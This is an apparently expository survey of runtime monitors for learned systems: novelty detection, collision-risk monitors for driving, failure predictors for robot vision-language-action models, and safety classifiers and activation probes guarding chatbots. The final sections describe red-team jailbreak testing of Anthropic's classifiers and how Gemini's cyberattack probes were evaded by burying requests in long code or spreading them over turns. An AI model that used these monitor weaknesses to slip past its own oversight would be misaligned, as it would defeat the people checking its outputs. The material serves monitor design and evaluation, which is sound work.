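Reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance both measure how unfamiliar an input is. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection and usually test it by mixing familiar images with images from another source and measuring how well the monitor separates them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is the wrong test. A monitor is meant to catch a model's errors, and the inputs the model gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope, are not the same as the unfamiliar ones.

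A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly. In one example, brightening a set of photographs lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would have discarded about four correct answers for each wrong one. A network can also get a familiar image wrong, and a novelty monitor accepts the error because the image is not unusual. Further brightening lowered the accuracy to 55.2% and then 37.9%, and any line between ordinary and unfamiliar photographs along that scale would be arbitrary.

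Guérin and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. They ran 54 tests, using two network designs and three standard image collections, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new kinds of object, some contained blurred, brightened or coarsened images, and others contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed more when the images were altered or attacked, and it also rejected many of the network's correct answers.

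The share of missed errors depends on how many images are unfamiliar, so it could be far higher on a road. Take a network that gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong, as in the brightness example. If it processes 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new kinds of object, it makes 10,630 errors and the perfect detector catches 94% of them. With only 100 images of new kinds of object, it makes 730 errors and the detector catches 14%.

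Guérin and colleagues also ran six existing monitors through the 54 tests and found that the monitor that was best at detecting novelty was not always the one that caught the most errors. A network usually gets a few of its own training images wrong, 127 out of 50,000 in one case. Leaving these images out of the training data that defined "normal" raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The later paper *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by the errors they catch, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls novelty detection "at best, a rough proxy" for model errors.

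There is still a good case for using novelty as a warning. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a network is always wrong about a new kind of object, so a monitor that correctly flags one has also caught an error. Novelty detection also needs no recorded failures. Stocco and Calzana point out that if engineers knew the unexpected conditions in advance, they would use them to train a better driving network. A monitor trained on past failures can also go wrong in new conditions, and a novelty score may show when to distrust it. Guérin and colleagues' critique concerns how researchers evaluate monitors, and they say that most novelty methods can be used to detect errors without modification.

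*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) evaluated novelty scores in this way on two driving systems. It used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Novelty was a useful warning for LaneSegNet, which turns camera images into a map of the lanes. Three novelty scores achieved between 0.636 and 0.729 at predicting an average lane error above half a metre. The best one flagged 16% of frames, which had an average error of 0.66 m, against 0.47 m for the rest. For VAD, which turns camera images into a planned path, two novelty scores achieved only 0.500 and 0.526. The value of novelty therefore depends on the monitored system, so a designer has to measure it on that system's own errors.

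### Forecasting a safety measure

Some perception errors do no harm, so *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) proposes a monitor that forecasts whether the vehicle is about to break a safety requirement.

They explain the method with an aircraft that taxis along a runway, using a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from the centreline. The requirement is to stay within 5 m, so the safety measure is

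*y* = |distance from the centreline| − 5

which reaches zero when the aircraft breaks the requirement. The monitor takes the recent values of *y*, the network's recent outputs and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. From these it forecasts *y* over the next few moments as a range of possible values, and it uses the unfavourable end of the range.

Suppose the aircraft is 3 m from the centreline and drifting outwards, so *y* is −2. The middle forecast for two seconds ahead is −0.8, which would be safe. If the forecast also gives a 5% chance that *y* will exceed 0.3, a monitor that uses this upper value raises an alarm while there is still time to steer back.

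Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks on aircraft taxiing and on keeping a car in its lane. A Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for time series, was the most accurate when it forecast only as far ahead as the minimum time needed to react. The monitor doesn't need access to the perception model's internal values, so it suits manufacturers who buy that model from a supplier.

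The method needs a reliable measurement of *y* up to the present, which Sharifi and colleagues obtain from GPS positions. If *y* is the distance to a pedestrian, the car's only source may be the perception model. The forecast would then start from the same estimates that the monitor is supposed to check.

### Monitors for end-to-end driving models

Conventional driving software has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. An end-to-end model such as VAD is trained as a single system that turns sensor data into a planned path, so its monitor can check the path directly.

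*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called RiskMonitor. Developers usually train end-to-end planners with a penalty for any planned path that overlaps another road user. RiskMonitor learns to predict whether that penalty would apply, using the planner's last internal values before it produces the path. A stronger version also uses the positions of other road users' predicted paths relative to the car's own. On recorded drives, this version caught half of the collisions, and 46.5% to 63.1% of its alarms were correct, depending on the planner. In a simulator built around dangerous encounters, 95% of its alarms were correct at the same detection rate, partly because about half of the cases there were collisions. When Xiong and colleagues made the simulated car brake at each alarm, one planner's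 collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor for Apollo, a conventional software system from the Chinese company Baidu. The monitor reads the messages from all four modules over the last five frames, a quarter of a second, and estimates whether a collision will happen within three seconds. The researchers tested it in a simulator on highway cut-ins and at an intersection without protected turns.

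The table gives results for all three studies. The false alarm rates follow from the precision and failure rates that the researchers report.

| Monitor | What counts as unsafe | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani and colleagues, using VAD's internal values | The plan differs from the human driver's path by over 2 m on average, or adds a collision | 49% of failed plans | 7% of sound plans | Up to 3 s, the length of the plan |
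| Advani and colleagues, using the planned path and the car's motion | As above | 57% of failed plans | 3% of sound plans | Up to 3 s |
| Xiong and colleagues, in the simulator | The planned path leads to a collision | 50% of such plans | 3% of other plans | Up to the length of the plan |
| Cheng and colleagues, highway | A collision follows within 3 s | 49% of dangerous frames; 25 of 25 collisions | 7% of safe frames; 42 of 50 safe drives | Median 4.2 s |
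| Cheng and colleagues, intersection | As above | 65% of dangerous frames; 98 of 99 collisions | 5% of safe frames; 26 of 33 safe drives | Median 2.8 s |

Advani and colleagues' two rows bear on whether a monitor needs access to a model's internal values. An activation probe that used 512 of VAD's internal values reached an AUROC of 0.844. A monitor that used only 24 numbers, describing the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion, reached 0.900. Combining the two gave 0.890, so the internal values added nothing measurable. The comparison somewhat favours the 24 numbers because the planned path is part of the definition of failure. So Advani and colleagues also tested whether the monitors could predict the car passing within a metre of another road user, which depends on positions that the 24 numbers leave out. Both monitors scored only about 0.70. Much of their success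 at predicting failed plans therefore comes from predicting disagreement with a human driver, which is often harmless.

Older methods did badly in Cheng and colleagues' test. The researchers gave an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle the same module messages and set its threshold for the same 5% false alarm rate. It caught 11% of dangerous frames on the highway and 23% at the intersection. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driving rules described in the previous section, caught none on the highway and 2% at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues attribute such results to the rules' reliance on a few simple relations between speeds and distances.

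Their own monitor has a serious false-alarm problem that is hard to see from the percentages of frames. It raised at least one false alarm in 42 of the 50 highway drives that ended safely. Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames reduced this only to 39. At the intersection, the same requirement cut the number from 26 to 18 of the 33 safe drives, but the monitor then missed eight collisions instead of one.

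The median highway warning of 4.2 seconds is also less impressive than it looks, because the monitor learned to recognise collisions only up to three seconds away. At least half of the warnings therefore began on frames that the researchers had labelled safe, and some may have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash. The test drives were full of sudden cut-ins and hard braking, so ordinary traffic might set off fewer alarms. But in drives like these, a car that braked at every alarm would brake needlessly in most of the drives where no crash was coming.

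## Detecting that a robot is about to fail its task

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", into robot movements. One model can attempt many tasks, including some it was not trained on, but it often fails. *SAFE* puts typical success rates at 80 to 90% on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones. If a monitor detects trouble early, the robot can stop, back up or ask for help.

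Most of these models plan several movements at a time. The robot carries out the first few, and then the model makes a new plan from new images. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first movement until the robot succeeds or reaches the time limit.

Researchers have built monitors based on four signs that a run is going wrong: successive plans contradict each other, the robot falls behind schedule, the model's internal values look unfamiliar, or those values resemble ones recorded in earlier failures.

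### Plans that contradict each other

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called STAC that compares the overlapping parts of a robot's successive plans. If a model plans eight movements and the robot carries out four before the next plan, the last four movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one. These movements should roughly agree when the run is going well.

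Comparing one old plan with one new plan can mislead, because a model that samples its plans at random may go left around an obstacle in one and right in the next, even when both routes are good. STAC therefore samples many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance *D* between the old set and the new set. Its score is the running total, *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₜ, which increases with slight but persistent jitter as well as with sudden changes. Engineers need only successful runs to set the threshold, which is the total that, say, 5% of those runs exceed.

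In one simulated task, two robots had to close boxes, some of unfamiliar sizes. STAC classified 96% of runs correctly. Three monitors, which scored how unfamiliar the robots' observations were, raised an alarm in every successful run with an unfamiliar box. Guérin and colleagues found the same confusion of novelty with error in vision networks.

STAC often misses failures in which the robot consistently does the wrong thing. In tests made up mainly of such failures, it caught only 44%. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to judge whether the robot was making progress, and the combined system caught 93%. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which they accept because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC alone caught eight of ten failures, and the combined system caught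 all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten failures are weak evidence, since a monitor that catches only 75% of failures would still catch all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

Sampling many plans is also slow. *SAFE* reports that sampling ten plans instead of one slowed π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, by a factor of 1.5. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) compare a single new plan with the old one. For each direction of movement, they divide the average gap between positions in the two plans by the distance that the new plan covers.

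For example, the old plan might put the gripper at 10, 11, 12 and 13 cm over the next four moments. If the new positions are 10, 11, 12 and 14 cm, the average gap between the plans is 0.25 cm, which divided by the new plan's 4 cm of movement gives a score of 0.06. If the new plan reverses to 10, 9, 8 and 6 cm, the average gap is 3.25 cm over the same distance, which gives 0.81. Successful robots sometimes change plan too, so the monitor smooths the score by adding 90% of its previous smoothed value to 10% of the new score. One such reversal raises the smoothed score from 0.06 to 0.14, and ten in a row raise it to 0.55.

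How well this signal works depends on the model. In Seligmann and colleagues' simulated tests, STAC was the best of six monitors for the model X-VLA and the worst for π0.5, a successor to π0. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) reports a similar split. Jerky motion predicted one model's failures well (AUROC 0.88) but predicted another's worse than chance (0.41). Counting how often the robot reversed direction worked for both.

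### Unfamiliar internal values

VLA-FAIL combines its plan comparison with a second score, the Mahalanobis distance described in the previous section, computed on the internal values in the model's last layer. Many of these models start each plan from random noise and refine it, so their internal values vary even when the scene does not. Seligmann and colleagues remove that variation by using the same noise every time they compute the score. They measure a distance for each movement in the plan and use the largest. The method needs the model's fine-tuning data but no examples of failures.

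This score often rises when a robot keeps repeating a failed grasp or falls back on a default movement that does not suit the scene, even though the plans may agree perfectly in both cases. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold. The whole monitor adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to a planning step of 77 to 136 milliseconds.

Combining the two signals can work worse than using the better one alone. On a real kitchen task with π0.5, the plan comparison alone scored 0.99, the internal values alone 0.62, and the combination 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that the monitor catches every failure without a false alarm. The reason to combine them is that an engineer rarely knows in advance which signal will suit a task, and the combination ranked among the best three monitors on nearly all tasks. It can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because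 the plans and internal values may both look normal.

### Falling behind schedule

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) look for a lack of progress in the internal values of the model π0.5. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the share of the run that remains, so a moment 5 seconds into a 20-second run gets 0.75. They then train an activation probe to estimate this share from the internal values. The labels depend only on timing, so nobody has to record a failure or mark up a video.

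At runtime, the monitor takes the probe's estimate of the share remaining and subtracts the share that should remain. If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, 0.4 should remain after 12 seconds, so an estimate of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3. Once a run passes the average length, the expected share becomes negative and the score keeps rising even if the estimate stays the same. A slow run that would have succeeded can therefore cause a false alarm.

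The probe reached an AUROC of 0.788 on 600 simulated runs and 0.78 on 120 real ones, with failures making up half of each set. These figures compare single moments. In simulation, the probe scored a moment from after a failure higher than a normal one about 79% of the time. The test therefore measures how well the probe recognises a failure that has already happened. When Bhardwaj and colleagues judged each simulated run by its highest score, the AUROC was 0.909.

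An operator needs to know how many failures the monitor will catch, how soon, and how many false alarms it will raise. With a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the probe had caught none of the simulated failures a quarter of the way through the run. It had caught 19% by halfway, 54% by three-quarters and 64% by the end.

If 20 of every 100 runs fail, an operator with this monitor would get about 13 genuine alarms and four false ones, and would miss seven failures. If two of every 100 fail, about one alarm in five would be genuine. Most of the genuine alarms would come in the second half of a run, possibly after the cup has fallen.

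The real-robot score also varies greatly between tasks. It was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where the probe usually scored failed moments as safer than the others. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance during a normal movement, and that a spill covers little of the image. Versions of the probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same pouring runs. A plain average of the six task scores is 0.72, below the reported 0.78. With only 20 runs per task, none of these figures is precise.

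### Learning from recorded failures

STAC, VLA-FAIL and Progress Probes can all be built without recorded failures, although engineers still need some to measure how many failures each monitor catches. *SAFE* describes a probe that learns from failures directly, an idea adapted from research on false statements by language models. In plots of the internal values of π0-FAST, a variant of π0, failing runs on different tasks drifted into the same region, so one probe might work for many tasks.

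They built two versions. One converts the internal values at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds up these numbers over the run. The other uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier steps forward. On simulated tasks left out of training, they averaged AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, against 0.74 for the best alternative, and added less than a millisecond per step. For the real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 failed and 30 successful runs on each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures in all.

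SAFE needs only one label per run, success or failure, but applies it to every step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, this labels the good grasp as a failure. The paper's probe learns to give a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one, and to score the steps after the sharpest rise in score higher than those before it. It can then locate the failure without anyone marking when it happened. *FailureSpot* (2026) instead uses marked failure times, but for only 15% of the data.

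### Training only on the moments before failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that a probe can learn the wrong thing even from correctly labelled failures. After a cup has fallen, for example, the model's internal values reflect the fallen cup, so a probe trained on them learns to recognise accidents that have already happened. They therefore train their monitor, VLA-TuG, on failed runs only up to the moment of failure. They discard the later steps because labelling them as safe would contradict the rest of the training data.

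At each planning step, the monitor averages the model's internal values separately for each of the two camera views and for the instruction, giving three lists of 2,048 numbers. An LSTM combines these lists with its summary of earlier steps to produce a failure score. A second output estimates which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. Training takes 6.8 seconds on one graphics card. Scoring a step takes 0.12 milliseconds on the card or 0.94 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

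Podolinsky and colleagues used 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. Their published dataset contains 3,180 annotated simulated runs, about half of them failures, and they also tested the monitor on 399 real runs. Google's Gemini model labelled the videos, marking each failure at the first visible sign of the mistake that caused it or, if there was no single mistake, at the point when a human operator would have taken over.

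The table gives each monitor's early-detection score on tasks it was not trained on. The score is the percentage of failures that the monitor flags by the marked time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that ranked runs at random would score at most 20%.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent version | SAFE, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 simulation, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
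| LIBERO-10 simulation, GR00T (Nvidia's model) | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X simulation, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X simulation, new combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X simulation, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

VLA-TuG's clearest advantage is on new skills, where it scores 30% higher than SAFE's recurrent version. The training method seems to be the reason. When Podolinsky and colleagues labelled every step of a failed run as failing, as SAFE does, their own probe's score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6. The choice of labels mattered much less on LIBERO-10.

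The real-robot result is much weaker. The score fell from 47.6 on familiar tasks to 25.8 on new ones, and the lead over SAFE is too small to matter. Marking every failure one second later puts SAFE ahead.

Predicting the type of failure was also hard. On new skills, the three types the monitor ranked most likely included the correct one 56% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

### What happened to the guarantees on new tasks

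Podolinsky and colleagues chose the alarm threshold with a calibration procedure in which the user sets a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch early. The procedure certifies a threshold if the held-out data support both targets, and otherwise returns none. A later section explains how calibration provides this guarantee. They repeated the procedure in 14 trials that divided the LIBERO-X tasks differently.

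On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified trial. The guarantee does not formally extend to new tasks, because they differ from the calibration data. The table shows how often each target held on new tasks.

| Highest false alarm rate allowed | Lowest early detection rate required | Trials certified | False alarm target held on new tasks | Early detection target held on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
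| 10% | None could be certified | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The false alarm target therefore held in 40 to 86% of certified trials and the early detection target in 57 to 90%. According to the paper's abstract, the bounds on both kinds of error remained valid in up to 86% of runs, but 86% is the best result for false alarms alone. The two targets can't hold together more often than the one that holds less often, so with 50% false alarms allowed, both held in at most four of the ten certified trials.

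On new tasks, a common calibration method that bounds only false alarms met the same targets, from 15% upwards, in at most 21% of trials. This comparison favours VLA-TuG, because the older method returned a threshold in all 14 trials, while VLA-TuG's figures leave out the trials in which it certified none. Across all 14 trials, VLA-TuG gave a threshold that met its false alarm target in four to six. Certifying no threshold is still useful, because an engineer learns before deployment that the monitor cannot meet the requirement. The certified rates are also modest, since a user who accepts false alarms in up to 20% of successful runs is assured of catching only 35% of failures early, and only on familiar tasks.

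### Whether an early alarm is early enough

An alarm raised before the visible mistake may still come too late to save the run. *RESCUE* (2026) tested this by restarting failed simulated runs from many intermediate points to find the last one from which the robot could still succeed. When the robot simply carried on from each point, every monitor tested raised its alarm too late in more than half of the runs that allowed a comparison. But that last point often came early, so a late alarm does not by itself show that a monitor is bad. For one model, alarms at random times were too late in about 73% of the failures that could have been rescued.

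*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) uses a different standard, the shortest time in which the robot has completed the task. Its monitor, which keeps learning after deployment, raised an alarm before that time in 48% of failing runs, compared with 39% for a monitor that did not keep learning. An alarm before that time does not guarantee that the robot could still recover. The learning monitor's false alarm rate was 8 to 9% in the ordinary tests but rose to between 19 and 37% when several conditions changed together.

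### A dropped cup and a struck hand

A robot can fail its task without endangering anyone, for example by dropping a cup in an empty room. It can also hit someone's hand on the way to the shelf and still complete the task by putting the cup down neatly. Most of the experiments above would record the second case as a success and count an alarm as false. None of VLA-TuG's ten failure types involves a person, except possibly "other".

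*MANIGUARD* (2026) checked simulated runs against formal safety rules and found that 6 to 21% of successful runs broke a rule, depending on the fine-tuned model. Even a perfect detector of task failure would not flag any of these runs.

*How VLAs Fail Differently* describes a two-armed robot that failed to pass a cube from one gripper to the other in 19 of 50 runs. The robot often broke its speed limits, but these violations predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. Counting its changes of direction predicted failure much better, with an AUROC of 0.91. A speed limit can still protect a person nearby, even when breaking it doesn't predict task failure.

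The two kinds of monitor overlap. Erratic movements can knock things over or hit someone, so STAC's signal is somewhat relevant to physical safety. *SafeLoop* (2026) compared its own hazard monitor with SAFE followed by backtracking. SAFE left slightly fewer body-level hazards (4.4% vs. 5.2%) but more hazards involving objects (9.9% vs. 6.8%). A failure probe can therefore prevent some dangerous contact, but it was not designed to measure how close the robot is to people.

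Protecting people requires a monitor that estimates distance or contact. The separation rule for shared workspaces does this with a formula. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a collision-avoidance layer to an existing vision-language-action model. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) provides simulated tests with a person or a hand in the robot's workspace.

General vision-language models cannot yet replace measurement well. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested three of them on recognising contact and warning of an imminent collision. The best result was 56% on a measure that combines precision and detection rate and weights each category equally. A human expert reached 74% on the same clips.

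Timing is another obstacle. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a collision may happen while a monitor is still diagnosing the problem. Even VLA-TuG, which runs in less than a millisecond, gets new internal values only when the model makes a new plan. That happened every 0.4 seconds in the LIBERO-X simulations and every 0.12 seconds on the real robot. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in the longer interval and 19 cm in the shorter one, so a robot working near people also needs a sensor that checks for them between plans.

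## Detecting unsafe conversation

A chat system's monitor works from text, or from the values the language model computes while processing that text, because the system has no laser or pressure sensor. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed accounts of monitors for deliberate misuse, in which a user tries to get dangerous information out of a model. Distress and delusion are harder to detect because they can build up over many messages that each look ordinary.

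### The message, the reply and the exchange

Developers can place a classifier at three points. An input classifier scores the user's message before the model answers, an output classifier scores the reply, and an exchange classifier scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The context matters because a reply such as "yes, that should be enough", which is harmless when the user has asked about flour, is alarming when the question was about tablets.

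*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) combines an input classifier with an output classifier to protect Anthropic's Claude models. Because chat systems show a reply while the model is still writing it, the output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. When a score passes the threshold, the system stops the reply, but the user may already have read part of it.

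*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with one exchange classifier, which checks the user's message and then keeps scoring the exchange as the reply grows. To compare the designs, testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack method counted as a serious weakness if it got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the older pair's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five, so the result is only mild evidence that the new design is safer. The exchange classifier also took 50% more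 computation to run.

### Training examples from a written constitution

A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, and real conversations about making weapons are rare. Sharma and colleagues generated their examples from a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications.

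A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests that cover every category. It then writes both harmful and harmless replies to each request, and another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples, add simulated attacks, and mix in ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. The permitted categories are as important as the forbidden ones, because without them a classifier might learn to flag anything that mentions a chemical.

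When the policy changes, developers can edit the list and generate new examples. Robot engineers can't adapt as easily, because they need recorded failures for a monitor such as SAFE. However, the generated examples may not cover all the ways real users write.

A system with classifiers trained in this way refused over 95% of simulated attacks not used in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

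### Why one high score is not enough

Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost with an activation probe, which reuses values the language model has already computed. At token *t*, the probability that the exchange is harmful is

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ), with *z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

where *h*ₜ is the list of activations, *w* the list of learned weights and *b* a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The probe takes activations from every layer, because using fewer layers made it less accurate. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

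A score at every token also gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. If a spurious high score occurred at one token in 100,000, a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of being cut off. During training, the probe therefore averages its scores over the last 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +8. The high score alone corresponds to a probability of 99.97%, but the average score is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%. If all 16 tokens score +3, the average is +3 and the probability is 95%, so sustained evidence still raises an alarm. In operation, the monitor uses a running average, which requires storing only one number. VLA-FAIL smooths its comparison of robot plans in much the same way.

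Training raises the same labelling problem as in SAFE. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*), where *z̄*ₜ is the token's average score and *τ* is a constant set to 1. A token with an average score of +3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. The probe can therefore score the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as safe with almost no penalty, but it gets a heavy penalty for any confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

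On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier adversarial tests, the probe was almost as accurate as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. But it flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did, which is a good reason not to use the probe alone to decide which requests to refuse.

### From one classifier to a cascade

In a cascade, an alarm from the first monitor only triggers a second check, so more false alarms are tolerable at that stage. Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade screened all traffic with a small text classifier and passed about 10% of it to a classifier three times the size. If one check by the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so it was the obvious place to reduce compute.

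In the final system, the probe screens traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the text classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. Combining them works well because a probe and a text classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do.

| System | Running cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real queries refused |
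|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's main figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the final system with the exchange classifier. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older pair, which used less compute than the exchange classifier. Some of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, since updating the larger classifier alone cut its compute by a factor of three.

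Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system alongside real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, and compared it with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the cascade or the probe. Adding the probe slightly increased refusals.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no single method that obtained answers to all eight questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. This is a strong result for the questions they tried. They also found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, but this is weaker evidence of improvement. At the older pair's rate, that many queries would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find a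 method that worked across questions against the cascade without a probe, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

### Short requests and very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that a probe can work well on short inputs and fail almost completely on long ones. The probes score users' inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble the everyday work of people who defend computer systems. The researchers trained most of the probes on short inputs, then tested them on requests placed among large amounts of ordinary computer code.

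The simplest probe averages its token scores over the whole input. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +5 and each of the 100,000 tokens of surrounding code scores −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has the same problem.

The redesigned probe computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so a harmful passage gets the same score however much code surrounds it. The table compares the designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify the same inputs.

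| Monitor | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks spread over several turns | False alarms on long, ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

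The probe in the fourth row relies on single tokens. It missed no long attacks, but it raised an alarm on 44% of long, ordinary inputs, because any one of a million tokens could produce a spurious high score. An attention probe trained directly on long inputs also solved the problem, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it was 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining cases to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the ranking might change for a service with different priorities. The margins of error also overlap, so the saving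 is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns.

### When no single message is alarming

A monitor that keeps the highest-scoring passage works when the evidence is all in one passage, but it does not help with distress that shows only gradually, as when someone mentions poor sleep on Monday and a skipped meal on Wednesday.

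Suppose that one user in 1,000 is in serious difficulty, and that each of five such remarks is three times as common among these users as among others. After one remark, the chance that the user is in difficulty is about 3 in 1,000, and a monitor that scores each remark alone can never give a higher estimate. If the remarks were independent, all five together would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the chance to about 20%. The true figure would be lower because the remarks aren't fully independent. For example, someone who sleeps badly may also eat badly.

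*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) makes the same criticism of guardrails that judge outputs one at a time. A monitor could keep a running total, as STAC does for robots. But the total would also rise during long, healthy use, so someone who chats every day might eventually set off an alarm with ordinary complaints. OpenAI's notes on earlier safety-relevant exchanges avoid some of this problem by recording only what may matter later.

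### What the developers have measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of serious difficulty appear in ChatGPT.

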